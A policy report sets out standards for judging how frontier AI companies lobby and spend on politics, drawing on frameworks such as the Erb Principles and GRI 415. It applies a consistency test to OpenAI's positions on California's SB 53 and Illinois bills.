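# Standards for Responsible Corporate Political Conduct, Applied to Frontier AI Developers

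## What is being judged: companies, laws and forms of political influence

Corporate political activity is anything a company does to influence government, including lobbying, political spending, litigation over policy and public campaigns. Corporate political responsibility is the idea that a company's responsibility for how it uses that influence goes beyond obeying the law. Both terms come from research on business in general, much of it about climate policy. They also apply to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, which lobby on the first laws written to govern them. These companies and their executives also fund political groups with a stake in those laws.

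### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Legislators needed something they could measure, so they used computing power. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the bill that rewrote New York's frontier safety law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The bill's heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue together with their affiliates. The looser definition is better for judging a firm's political conduct, which does not depend on whether its latest model crosses a computing threshold.

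This report assesses six companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; Microsoft, which holds a large stake in OpenAI and also trains its own models; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Five of the six developers are now publicly traded or part of a company that is, two of them only since 2026. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet have been listed for many years. xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Anthropic closed its public offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*), and its finance chief told staff in August that the target was 2027 (Kanchwala,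 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*). For most of 2025 and 2026, half the group had no duty to report to public shareholders, so a lack of public information about those three firms may reflect their private status as much as any wish to hide.

A listed company must file audited accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and describe material risks and lawsuits, but no SEC rule makes it itemise its political spending. Listing does expose it to pressure from shareholders, who can put a proposal for fuller disclosure to a vote. Thomas Lyon, a scholar of business and politics, observes in *The Meaning of Corporate Political Responsibility* that more and more companies face such votes. The pressure is weak where one person controls the outcome, as at SpaceX, where Musk holds 84% of the votes according to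 Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

The New York bill, as Assembly member Alex Bores introduced it in January 2026, requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded developer has to name only those who own 50% or more. The threshold is probably higher for publicly traded developers because federal securities law already makes large holdings in them public.

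### The channels of influence and what the law makes public

Companies can influence US government in at least six ways that matter here, and the disclosure rules differ sharply from one to the next.

Registered lobbying is the largest form of political influence by spending. Federal lobbying came to around $7 billion in each two-year election cycle from 2010 to 2020, according to Lyon's figures, well above what outside groups reported spending on elections. *Corporate Political Responsibility*, a paper for the intergovernmental body International IDEA (Zinnbauer, 2022), attributes 87% of federal lobbying in 2020 to business. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company with its own lobbyists reports every quarter how much it spent, which bills and issues it worked on, which chambers and agencies its lobbyists contacted, and who those lobbyists were. It does not have to report whether it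 supported a bill, opposed it or wanted a clause changed, which officials its lobbyists met, or what they asked for.

The act also defines a lobbyist narrowly. An employee who spends less than 20% of their working time on lobbying does not have to register, so a chief executive who meets senators a few times a year will not normally be named in filings. Lyon describes "shadow lobbying" by people who do much the same work as lobbyists but call themselves advisers. He cites an estimate that it may be as large as disclosed lobbying, though data are scarce. States keep their own lobbying registers under their own rules, and federal filings do not cover what a company spends on lobbying in Sacramento or Albany.

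A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but must name its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. A company may not give its own money to a candidate for federal office, but it may give any amount to a super PAC. In 2010, the Supreme Court opened the way to this by ruling in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* that independent political spending by corporations is protected speech. Lyon puts outside spending at about $500 million in the 2010 election cycle and about $3.3 billion in 2020, most of it by super PACs. Super PACs' reports to the Federal Election Commission are the best public record of election money in the country, but a named donor can itself be an organisation that keeps its donors private.

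That organisation is often a 501(c)(4), a US nonprofit that may campaign on policy, and to a limited extent in elections, generally without naming its donors to the public. Politics cannot legally be its "primary" activity, but it can give money to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the source. Lyon identifies this as a common way to spend on elections without triggering donor disclosure. The nonprofit's public annual tax return shows its total income and its grants to other organisations, but not its donors' names. With the usual extension, a group that runs on the calendar year can file its 2026 return as late as November 2027, so outsiders cannot yet have a full picture of what such groups did in the 2026 elections.

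Trade associations fall under a neighbouring section, 501(c)(6), which sets similar limits on political activity and gives funders similar privacy. An association that lobbies registers and reports under its own name. The public can see what it spent and on which bills, but not how much of the money came from each member or which members wanted the position it took. However, tax law requires most associations either to tell members what share of their dues went to lobbying or to pay a tax on the amount. A company that says it cannot put a figure on its lobbying through associations can therefore usually be more precise.

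Companies may also spend without limit on state ballot measures, in which voters decide on a proposed law. California matters most here because it lets anyone who gathers enough signatures put a statute on the ballot. Committees that campaign for or against a measure must report their donors to the state and name the largest ones in their advertisements, so a company that pays directly is unlikely to stay hidden. Using a measure as a bargaining tool is less visible. California lets proponents withdraw an initiative before it qualifies for the ballot, so a well-funded sponsor can offer to withdraw it in exchange for concessions from legislators.

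Executives' personal gifts are the hardest channel to classify. In the 2025–26 cycle, an individual could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election and a super PAC any amount. The committee that receives the money reports the name, occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200. This makes the gift easy to find, but it is legally the executive's own, and the company does not have to disclose it. The law bars the company from reimbursing the executive. Disclosure law does not settle whether a founder's gift of many millions to a group that campaigns on the founder's own industry should count as the company's act, so that remains a matter of judgement. If the founder gives to a 501(c)(4) instead, the public generally will not see the gift.

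Companies can influence politics in ways that no political register records. Lyon lists support for think tanks, strategic philanthropy, advertising meant to shape opinion, and astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign paid for by an interested party as if it came from independent citizens or groups. Lyon concludes that US disclosure rules are too lax for anyone to total corporate political spending, and that the published figures are a lower bound. As a result, a company that uses the disclosed channels will look more politically active than one that spends the same amount through nonprofits.

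### Three state laws

Much of the political conduct at issue concerns three state laws on frontier safety. All three center on "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

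California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports on new models, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects employees who report safety violations. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the advocacy group Encode among the outside organisations behind the bill.

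New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and rewrote it in 2026. The act imposes much the same publishing duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Developers must also register with a new state office and help fund it. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, generally follows the stronger of the two earlier laws where they differ, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Unlike either earlier law, it also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party of whether the developer has complied with the rules on safety frameworks.

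In early December 2026 only California's law was in force, having taken effect on 1 January. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. New York has opened registration, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. In Illinois, audits follow from 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of the safety framework duty in 2028 as well, while DLA Piper mentions a delay only for the audits.

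The federal government could still override all three state laws, which is called preemption. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) noted that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law that regulates AI developers. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would set aside state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The dispute continued at the end of November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described a privacy group's campaign against every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. Because one federal statute could undo all three laws, Washington is at least as important a place for developers to lobby as the three state capitals.

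### Lawful, responsible, and right about the policy

Arguments about AI companies in politics often mix three separate questions: whether the company broke the law, whether it behaved responsibly, and whether the policy it wanted was good.

Suppose a developer opposes the Illinois audit rule. It registers its lobbyists, testifies under its own name, and gives lawmakers the same reasons it gives the public. This conduct is lawful and, on most accounts, responsible, even if the developer is wrong to oppose the rule. Suppose another developer supports the rule and pays, through a nonprofit, for a supposed citizens' movement in favour of it. Even if the policy is good and every payment is legal, this developer has misled legislators about who is speaking to them. A critic who cares only about getting audits will wrongly rate the second developer above the first.

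Many companies would prefer to be judged only on whether they obey the law. Zinnbauer finds that business has largely reduced political responsibility to compliance, meaning filing reports, respecting limits and avoiding bribery. Lyon sets out the reasoning behind this view, which treats business as a game that a firm should try to win within the rules. He objects that the players help write the rules. His objection is especially strong for frontier developers, because they are lobbying on rules that will bind them while legislators are still drafting those rules. The disclosure gaps described above further weaken the legal test, since a company can conceal a great deal without breaking any law.

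The merits of a policy are also a poor basis for judging conduct because informed people disagree about them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes so quickly. The Trump administration opposes state laws of this kind altogether, and Skadden, whose lawyers advise companies on compliance, describes these laws as an emerging patchwork. A developer that asks Congress for a single national rule may be trying to escape regulation, or it may sincerely think one rule is better than many. A rating that assumed either motive would mostly measure whether the company agreed with the rater.

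Standards of responsible political conduct address how a company uses its influence. This is close to Zinnbauer's definition, which concerns the norms and practices a company should follow to take part responsibly in policymaking. Lyon's is broader. Besides transparency and accountability, it includes a commitment to argue publicly for policies that sustain markets, society and the natural world, so a firm that lobbied openly for a harmful subsidy would fail it. A candid company with bad aims can score well under a standard that omits this commitment. The consistency test partly corrects for this by comparing what a company says it wants from policy with what it asks lawmakers for. Assessors can apply it whether or not they share the company's view.

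In this report, "political hardball" means lawful but aggressive political conduct that fails one or more of the criteria. Most of what critics have accused the developers of in 2025 and 2026 fits this definition.

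## Choosing the standard: what existing frameworks require

Several bodies have published standards for how companies should behave in politics. Six of these standards matter most for judging frontier developers, although none treats AI as a separate industry. Any examples they include are mostly from fields such as climate, food or tobacco.

### Six frameworks

The Erb Principles are the broadest of the six. The Erb Institute, a business research centre at the University of Michigan, developed them with a taskforce of business leaders and launched them in March 2023. Lyon and Doty's *The Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* gives the full text. Both writers have a stake in the principles, since Lyon is the institute's faculty director and Elizabeth Doty directs the taskforce. According to the Erb Institute's *Erb Principles*, more than 40 groups from across the political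 spectrum had input into the drafting. The principles separate foundational duties from discretionary ones, which are opportunities to show leadership.

| Principle | Foundational duties | Discretionary duties |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Use company resources and management authority only for the company's own views, and within the law; do not coerce employees, shareholders or others; have an authentic basis for taking part | None |
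| Accountability | Work to align political activity, including that of trade associations and other third parties, with the company's commitments; set up governance to oversee it; correct mismatches | Consult a broad range of stakeholders when planning positions |
| Responsibility | Support competitive markets that limit costs to outsiders; support constitutional democracy and civic freedoms; argue in good faith and from evidence; try not to harm the environment, human rights or the public good | Promote civic engagement without bias; join public debate to advance the public good |
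| Transparency | Report oversight, direct spending and spending through third parties; explain positions, goals and affiliations; give elected representatives timely and accurate information | None |

Disclosing money that passes through other groups is therefore a basic duty under the Erb Principles. A frontier developer can easily show the "authentic basis" on AI law, because it is enough that its products contribute to the issue. Companies that endorse the principles begin with a much smaller commitment, which is to adopt the CPA-Zicklin Model Code or GRI 415, both described below, or a public policy against spending company funds on elections.

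*The Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2020), written by the consultancy Carnstone for the Meridian Institute, is far more specific. It is built around five principles: legitimacy, transparency, consistency, accountability and opportunity. Under the framework, a company should publish at least once a year which officials its lobbyists dealt with, what outcome they sought and what materials they handed over, apart from commercially sensitive ones. US federal filings leave out most of this. The company should also publish its lobbying spending, including the part of its association dues that funds lobbying, and should preferably make no political donations. It should audit its lobbying, publish the results and give employees an anonymous way to report breaches. The same rules apply to campaign groups, which matters for a fair assessment because many of the developers' critics lobby too.

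The *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024), which revised a 2010 text, is a standard for governments from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Only one of its sixteen clauses is addressed directly to companies and other lobbying groups, and it only encourages them to follow the rest. The standard covers attempts to persuade the media and the public as well as officials, and elections as well as legislation. Under it, governments should require companies to disclose what they do through trade associations, think tanks, charities and grassroots movements, and require lobbying groups to disclose who funds them. US law falls well short on funding disclosure, as the rules for 501(c)(4)s show. Transparency International welcomed the new text in its *Statement on the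 revised Recommendation of the OECD council*, but said its effect would depend on how governments implement it.

GRI sets standards for sustainability reports, in which companies describe their effects on society and the environment. The one specific requirement in its standard on politics, GRI 415 (GRI, 2016), is that a company report the total value of its direct and indirect political contributions, by country and recipient. Indirect contributions include support for a think tank or trade association linked to particular parties or causes. A company can easily avoid this requirement, because it applies only if the company itself decides that public policy is one of its most significant topics, and even then the company may leave information out if it gives a reason. GRI 415 recommends that companies report their lobbying positions but does not require it.

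GRI's (2026) draft replacement is much tougher and would require companies to report their positions, any gap between those positions and their public commitments, and their spending on each policy area. Its examples of indirect influence include political action committees, advocacy organisations and grassroots groups that a company funds or creates. GRI took comments on the draft until 10 April, and its *Topic Standard Project for Economic Impact* scheduled approval for the second quarter of 2026.

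The Center for Political Accountability, a US nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure, produces a model code and the CPA-Zicklin Index, which it publishes with a business ethics centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Companies can earn up to 70 points across 24 indicators for what they disclose on their websites, according to Inside Political Law, a legal blog. Mondaq's *Political Spending Transparency From Russell 1000 Companies Not So Much* lists the subjects covered, including payments to candidates, trade associations, 501(c)(4)s and ballot campaigns, as well as internal policies and board oversight. The index does not cover lobbying. A company can also score well while spending aggressively, because points are awarded for disclosure and oversight rather than restraint.

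The index's companion document, the Center for Political Accountability's *CPA-Zicklin Model Code of Conduct for Corporate Political Spending* (2022), sets out commitments for companies to adopt. The code has 12 provisions, according to the Erb Institute's *Tools and Resources to Help Companies Manage Political Spending Risk*. Mondaq's *Center for Political Accountability Introduces Guide to Model Code* explains that some go beyond the index. These commit the company to disclosing all its payments to 501(c)(4)s, super PACs and other groups that spend on elections, and to disclosing that it receives reports from the groups it funds.

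The last of the six, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Corporate influence in the political and regulatory sphere* (2022), applies the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main international standard in that field, to corporate political activity. Its central requirement is due diligence, meaning that a company should find out whom its political activity could hurt, act to prevent the harm and publish an account of what it did. This responsibility applies whether or not the activity is legal. The Working Group also recommends a yearly report on all political activity and spending, board approval of political engagement, and lobbying "red lines". If a trade association crosses one of these lines, the company should publicly leave the association.

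### How the frameworks compare

The Good Lobby, a campaign group based in Brussels, has scored 27 standards on how fully they cover corporate political activity. Its *Scorecard Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* ranks the Responsible Lobbying Framework first, with 139 points out of 200. The UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment are second with 117, and the Erb Principles are third with 116. The OECD's principles have 103, GRI has 66, and Bloomberg's standard is last with 20. The CPA-Zicklin documents and the Working Group's report are not among the 27.

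The Erb Principles lose points mainly for lack of detail. For instance, they do not specify that a company should list the policy files it lobbied on. The Good Lobby also faults them for omitting the political activities of employees, which is a serious gap for AI companies.

These scores measure how much a standard covers, and a company that endorses a high-scoring standard may still ignore it. The OECD's score is also out of date. The Good Lobby's *Scorecard OECD Principles for Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2024) rates the original principles, on the view that the 2024 revision has major gaps and leaves the principles themselves unchanged. The Good Lobby scores standards in eight categories, such as political contributions, influence through third parties, and internal policy. The more important limit here is that none of the eight covers how a company treats its critics, so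 a standard could get the top score without addressing the subject.

### Five criteria

None of the six frameworks can be used unchanged, partly because several assess a company's policy positions as well as its conduct. Carnstone's first principle is that responsible lobbying "will never be inconsistent with the public interest", even though Carnstone also argues that good lobbying differs from bad in its process, not its cause. Applying that principle to a developer that opposes the Illinois audit rule requires first deciding whether the rule is good. The Erb duty to champion healthy markets and the Working Group's call to avoid political aims that conflict with human rights raise the same difficulty. The five criteria below keep the duties about process and leave out these three.

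Consistency has the widest support. Under the Erb Principles, companies "actively strive for alignment" between their political activities and their commitments, and Carnstone expects responsible organisations to "practice what they preach". GRI 415 has the most easily tested wording, recommending that a company report any "differences between its lobbying positions and any stated policies, goals, or other public positions". A known weakness of the criterion is that a company that promises nothing cannot contradict itself. Inconsistencies are easier to find in developers with long, detailed policy statements than in those that publish little, so an assessor should record silence as missing evidence, not as a pass.

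Indirect spending is political money spent through another organization or person, and the criterion is that the company discloses it. The Erb clause covers "spending through trade associations or other third parties influencing on their behalf". The words "on their behalf" are open to dispute, because a company can fund a group and maintain that the group speaks only for itself. The Model Code covers payments to any outside group that spends on elections, whoever the group claims to act for, but it could miss a think tank or an advertising campaign that stays out of elections, which the Erb wording would catch. The criterion therefore uses both. The Working Group also suggests that companies refuse or restrict payments to groups that accept anonymous donations. That is a reasonable policy, but a company that funds such a group and publicly reports the payment has met the duty to disclose.

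Restraint toward critics means not using superior money or legal power to burden, expose or discredit people for their criticism. The lobbying frameworks barely cover it. The Erb Principles forbid companies to "pressure or coerce" stakeholders and commit them to support civic freedoms, but do not mention lawsuits or critics. Carnstone comes nearest with a clause against "spending disproportionate resources on lobbying to crowd out other interests", but that clause addresses volume, not retaliation. GRI 415 and the CPA-Zicklin documents deal with disclosure and governance instead. The OECD wants journalists and civil society groups protected from abusive lawsuits, but it gives that duty to governments and limits the protection to people who scrutinise lobbying or report breaches of the lobbying rules. The OECD also excludes lawyers' advice and representation in court proceedings from its scope.

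The field of business and human rights offers a firmer basis. The Working Group describes "strategic lawsuits against public participation", which "aim to intimidate and burden critics of a company in order to silence them". These are usually claims for libel, slander or restraint of business, and they can run for years and drain a small organisation's funds even if the company never wins. The Working Group reports concern about their growing use worldwide, citing its separate guidance on human rights defenders, the UN's term for people who act peacefully to protect human rights. It describes best practice for companies as avoiding any use of the courts that endangers human rights.

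Even this basis has gaps. The Working Group recommends that states pass laws against retaliatory lawsuits, but none of its twelve recommendations to companies mentions them. A third-party subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit, also differs from a libel claim, although it too can cost a small group a great deal. It is debatable whether campaigners for AI safety laws count as human rights defenders, though they probably do if they are warning of mass death, since the right to life is then at stake. The parts of the criterion about exposing and discrediting critics go beyond anything in the six texts. Restraint toward critics is therefore the least settled of the five criteria, and a finding against a company under it needs stronger evidence of purpose than a finding under the others. The criterion still allows a company to answer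 its critics and to sue over a real legal wrong.

The honest cooperation criterion covers a company's dealings with advocacy groups. The Erb Principles require that "contributions to policy-making and civic discourse are made in good faith". Carnstone adds that companies should look for chances to lobby alongside civil society groups where a shared position serves the public interest. The criterion adopts the good-faith requirement but not the duty to seek partners, since a developer may sincerely disagree with every group in the field. A developer that does cooperate should be open about its money and aims, and keep its agreements. Astroturfing, the opposite of honest cooperation, creates a false impression of public support, which the Working Group warns can make a policy change more likely.

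Internal oversight means that someone with authority over the company's political operation is answerable for it. Carnstone wants the board to have "clear oversight of lobbying policy positions" and of outside lobbyists and trade associations. The Center for Political Accountability's *CPA-Zicklin Framework for Corporate Political Spending* (2026) holds directors and officers accountable for the company's election-related spending, "no matter how financially immaterial it may seem". Board oversight of political spending is already common among large companies. *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index Finds Strong Corporate Support for Robust Political Disclosure* (Carroll, Pahlic and Freed, 2025) reports that 328 companies in the S&P 500 had general board oversight of it in 2025, up from 214 ten years earlier.

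### Where AI developers fit badly

Some of these mechanisms depend on public shareholders. Morrison (2025), in *Benchmarking Corporate Political Spending Practices & Disclosure*, reports that the 2025 index covers 494 companies in the S&P 500 and 489 others in the Russell 1000, both lists of large, publicly traded US companies. Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet are among them. The index does not cover OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI because all three were private when it fixed its two lists, in April and June 2025. They also faced none of the public shareholder votes that Carroll, Pahlic and Freed (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season*, describe as a continuing source of support for disclosure.

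The duties apply whether or not a company is listed on a stock market. GRI wrote its standard for organisations of any type or size, and the UN Guiding Principles apply to all businesses. A private developer can publish a list of its political payments as easily as a listed one. Private ownership removes the outside pressure to do so, and often the independence of the people meant to provide oversight. A listing does not always restore that independence, as Musk's voting control of SpaceX shows.

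Founders' personal fortunes are a harder problem, and the frameworks offer little guidance on them. The Erb Principles require that political activity using company resources reflect "the company's views, not those of the individual manager or officer". That rule protects shareholders from executives who spend company money on private causes, but in AI the worry is more often that executives will spend their own money on the company's cause. The OECD's definition of a lobbying actor excludes people "acting in a strictly personal capacity and not in association with others". The OECD does want senior executives to disclose outside roles and interests closely linked to lobbying, which is useful but covers only part of the problem. GRI counts what the organisation gives, and Carnstone likewise looks at charities and think tanks that the organisation supports.

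Read literally, most of these texts would not cover political spending that a developer's founder paid for personally, even if the founder and the company wanted the same bill defeated. An assessor therefore needs an attribution rule to decide which acts of executives, funded groups and associations count as the company's own, and has to write most of it without help from the frameworks.

Frontier developers are also unusual in warning publicly about their own product. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Working Group argues that political influence is more likely to damage human rights when a company's products pose "elevated and inherent risks" to health or the environment, and recommends that states consider stricter rules for their dealings with such industries. Its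 model is a World Health Organization treaty that requires states to protect public health policy from the tobacco industry's commercial interests.

The comparison with tobacco is only partly sound. Tobacco's harms are measured and undisputed, while catastrophic harm from AI is a forecast that experts argue over, and AI has large benefits that cigarettes lack. Lawmakers who kept AI companies at the distance appropriate for cigarette makers would also be writing safety rules without the people who understand the systems best. The Erb duty to give elected representatives accurate and timely information therefore fits better than exclusion. Still, the developers' warnings do make the consistency test more demanding. A company that has told the public its product might kill very large numbers of people owes a fuller explanation for opposing a safety requirement than a software firm would, though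 the warning does not commit it to support any particular bill.

### Two objections

In the United States, the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and *Citizens United* protects independent election spending. Carnstone's description of lobbying as a privilege that society can withdraw is therefore a poor description of US law. Some people would reject any standards for corporate political conduct on the ground that companies have a right to fight hard for their interests. The Working Group accepts that businesses "have a right to attempt to influence policy", provided they do it responsibly.

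Ed Dolan of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, also accepts the right but draws a different conclusion. He argues that because the Constitution does not allow companies to be shut out of politics, the public needs principles for judging how they take part. The Erb Institute's *How — and When — Companies Should Engage in the Political Process* summarises this argument with evident approval. The argument seems correct, because a constitutional right protects a company from the government, not from the opinion of outsiders who apply a voluntary standard.

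The objection is stronger against criteria that would limit how vigorously a company can advocate. Consistency, disclosure, honest cooperation and oversight do not limit this, since a developer can meet all four while spending as much as it likes to defeat any bill it dislikes. Carnstone's clause on disproportionate spending would limit it, and without some measure of what is proportionate, the clause would penalise companies simply for being rich. The criterion on critics therefore does not limit total spending. It does restrict what a company may do to its opponents, but they have the same right to petition, and a developer that uses legal costs to drive a small group out of a debate is exercising its own right in a way that restricts theirs.

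Disclosure carries a risk that the frameworks' supporters have begun to acknowledge. In their account of the 2026 season, Carroll and colleagues warn that political spending now brings "the regulatory risks of an executive eager to punish perceived enemies", in addition to the usual risk to a company's reputation. A developer that publicly funds the wrong side may lose government contracts or face hostile regulators. This is a serious reason to think carefully before spending, but a weaker reason to spend in secret, because the officials and voters whom the money is meant to influence still have an interest in knowing its source.

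The other objection is that if one developer discloses its political spending and leaves its critics alone while its rivals do neither, the rivals may write the law. A developer that considers itself the most careful can add that its defeat would make everyone less safe. The companies that endorsed the Erb Institute's *Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* concede part of this. In their statement there, they predict benefits "if a critical mass of companies commit", which implies that a company acting alone may see fewer of them.

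How much a company would lose depends on the criterion. Board oversight puts it at almost no disadvantage in a political fight, and honest dealing with advocacy groups may even win allies. Consistency is a disadvantage only for a company that wants to tell the public one thing and legislators another. Disclosure is a bigger disadvantage, since it shows rivals where the money is going and gives critics something to attack. A company that discloses gives up concealment, but it can still match its rivals' spending under its own name.

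Some evidence suggests that companies can bear this burden. In 2025, 112 companies in the S&P 500 scored 90% or more on the CPA-Zicklin Index, up from 103 the year before, according to Carroll and colleagues. All of them went well beyond what US law requires. But these figures do not establish that AI developers can bear it too. The index does not record whether open companies lose legislative battles to secretive ones, and few of the 112 are likely to have been among a handful of direct competitors lobbying over the first law to regulate their main product.

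Every developer can also make the competitive argument, and if all of them accept it, none will disclose. A developer that sincerely believes disclosing first would put it at too great a disadvantage can lobby for a law that requires its rivals to disclose too. Carnstone already lists this kind of advocacy among a company's duties, as joint work with civil society groups for stricter transparency rules.

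## Testing whether lobbying matches stated values

GRI and the Erb Institute both endorse the idea behind the consistency test, but neither explains how to carry it out.

### The procedure

An assessor can run the test in four steps.

1. Collect the company's public statements on regulation, such as policy papers, speeches and interviews, and note the date and any qualification. A company that supports federal testing rules has not promised to support state ones.
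2. Collect the company's positions on named bills from its letters, its testimony, the amendments it sought and its lobbying reports.
3. Match the two by issue and date. Compare each request with what the company had said by then, and also with how the company later described the request.
4. Classify each pair as consistent, inconsistent, or changed with an explanation. To earn the third label, the company must admit the change in public and give a reason that fits the timing. If half of a pair is missing, record no finding.

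Lobbying reports are the weakest evidence in the second step because they leave out what the company wanted. According to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile of OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, OpenAI reported spending over $300,000 on lobbying in California for the 2025–26 session and nearly $140,000 in New York in 2025. In Illinois, where it took some of its clearest positions, OpenAI had registered and hired a lobbying firm but had reported no spending by July 2026.

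Letters and testimony also leave out private conversations. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that in the summer of 2025, critics of SB 53 were making their case mostly in the office of its author, Senator Scott Wiener, rather than in public. The test is therefore harder on companies that put their requests in writing.

InfluenceMap, a London think tank, uses a more elaborate method to assess climate lobbying. For each company, its analysts build a grid of policy questions, such as carbon pricing, against types of evidence, such as consultation responses and press reports. They score the evidence in each cell from −2 for opposition to +2 for support, then take a weighted average to get the company's own score. They combine this with a score for its trade associations to produce a grade from A+ to F. They also measure separately how intensively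 the company lobbies.

The main difference is that InfluenceMap compares a company's positions with the policies needed to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement, not with the company's own promises. A firm that openly fights every carbon tax gets a poor grade from InfluenceMap but could pass a consistency test. AI policy has no benchmark with similar authority. The International AI Safety Report, the nearest equivalent to the UN's climate science reports, summarises evidence about risk but recommends no policies. InfluenceMap's separate score for trade associations is still worth copying.

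### OpenAI

OpenAI more or less asked for this test when it wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that its policy views "should be judged by what we say and do publicly".

OpenAI's early statements called for strong federal rules. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate committee that a federal agency license the most capable models. The next year California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test large models for safety. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter, arguing that regulation belonged to the federal government and that companies would leave the state. The two positions are consistent, since a company can want strict federal rules and no state ones.

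OpenAI's position became harder to defend in 2025. In March, according to the Revolving Door Project, Lehane took the White House a list of OpenAI's priorities that included preemption of state AI laws. In May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. By then, OpenAI was opposing state rules on the grounds that regulation should be federal, while also opposing the kind of federal rule it had once proposed.

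SB 53 is the most revealing case, because OpenAI has described its conduct on that bill in three different ways. The main document is an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). In it, Lehane asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for AI models, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had already said it would sign the EU code and had committed to evaluations with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so it would have qualified almost at once. Lehane argued that duplicate rules would burden American companies in their competition with China, and that federal agencies can run tests that no state can.

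A company can seek amendments to a bill without opposing it. A request to clarify a definition or move a deadline leaves the bill's duties in place, and legislators often need that kind of help. Requests can be judged by how much of the bill would still bind the company if they were granted. OpenAI's proposal would have treated a voluntary testing agreement with a federal agency as enough to comply. Such an agreement does not replace a published safety framework, incident reports to the state or protection for whistleblowers. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the groups behind the bill, said OpenAI was trying to gut the bill. The version Newsom signed contains a much narrower concession, which lets the state accept a designated federal standard in place of its own rule on incident reports.

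After the signing, Lehane said OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill. In October 2025, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon went further, writing that the company "did not oppose SB53" and had "provided comments for harmonization with other standards". In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi quoted both statements and called Kwon's denial absurd.

Kwon's denial is inconsistent with the letter, because a company that asks for an exemption from a bill's central duties, on terms it already meets, is opposing the bill in substance. Kwon can defend the denial on literal grounds, since the letter does not name SB 53 or ask for a veto. OpenAI also published the request on its own website, which is more than most lobbyists do.

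The third description came in September 2026, when *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". That was true by then but misleading as an account of 2025.

In Illinois, OpenAI backed two very different bills within weeks. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the first, SB 3444, in February 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). It would have shielded frontier developers from liability if a model caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have lost this protection only if they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had not published safety reports. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) noted that the bill required a public safety plan but had no means of enforcing it. Anat Lior, a specialist in AI liability at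 Drexel University, told Munis that victims of highly dangerous activities do not usually have to prove intent or recklessness.

OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. This does not fit well with its earlier statements. In the letter to Newsom, Lehane had worried that liability would drive *small* developers out of California, which is no argument for shielding the largest ones. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) offered a better rationale, favouring federal testing that prevents harm over relying mainly on accountability afterwards. That view is coherent, but SB 3444 would have cut accountability without adding any federal testing.

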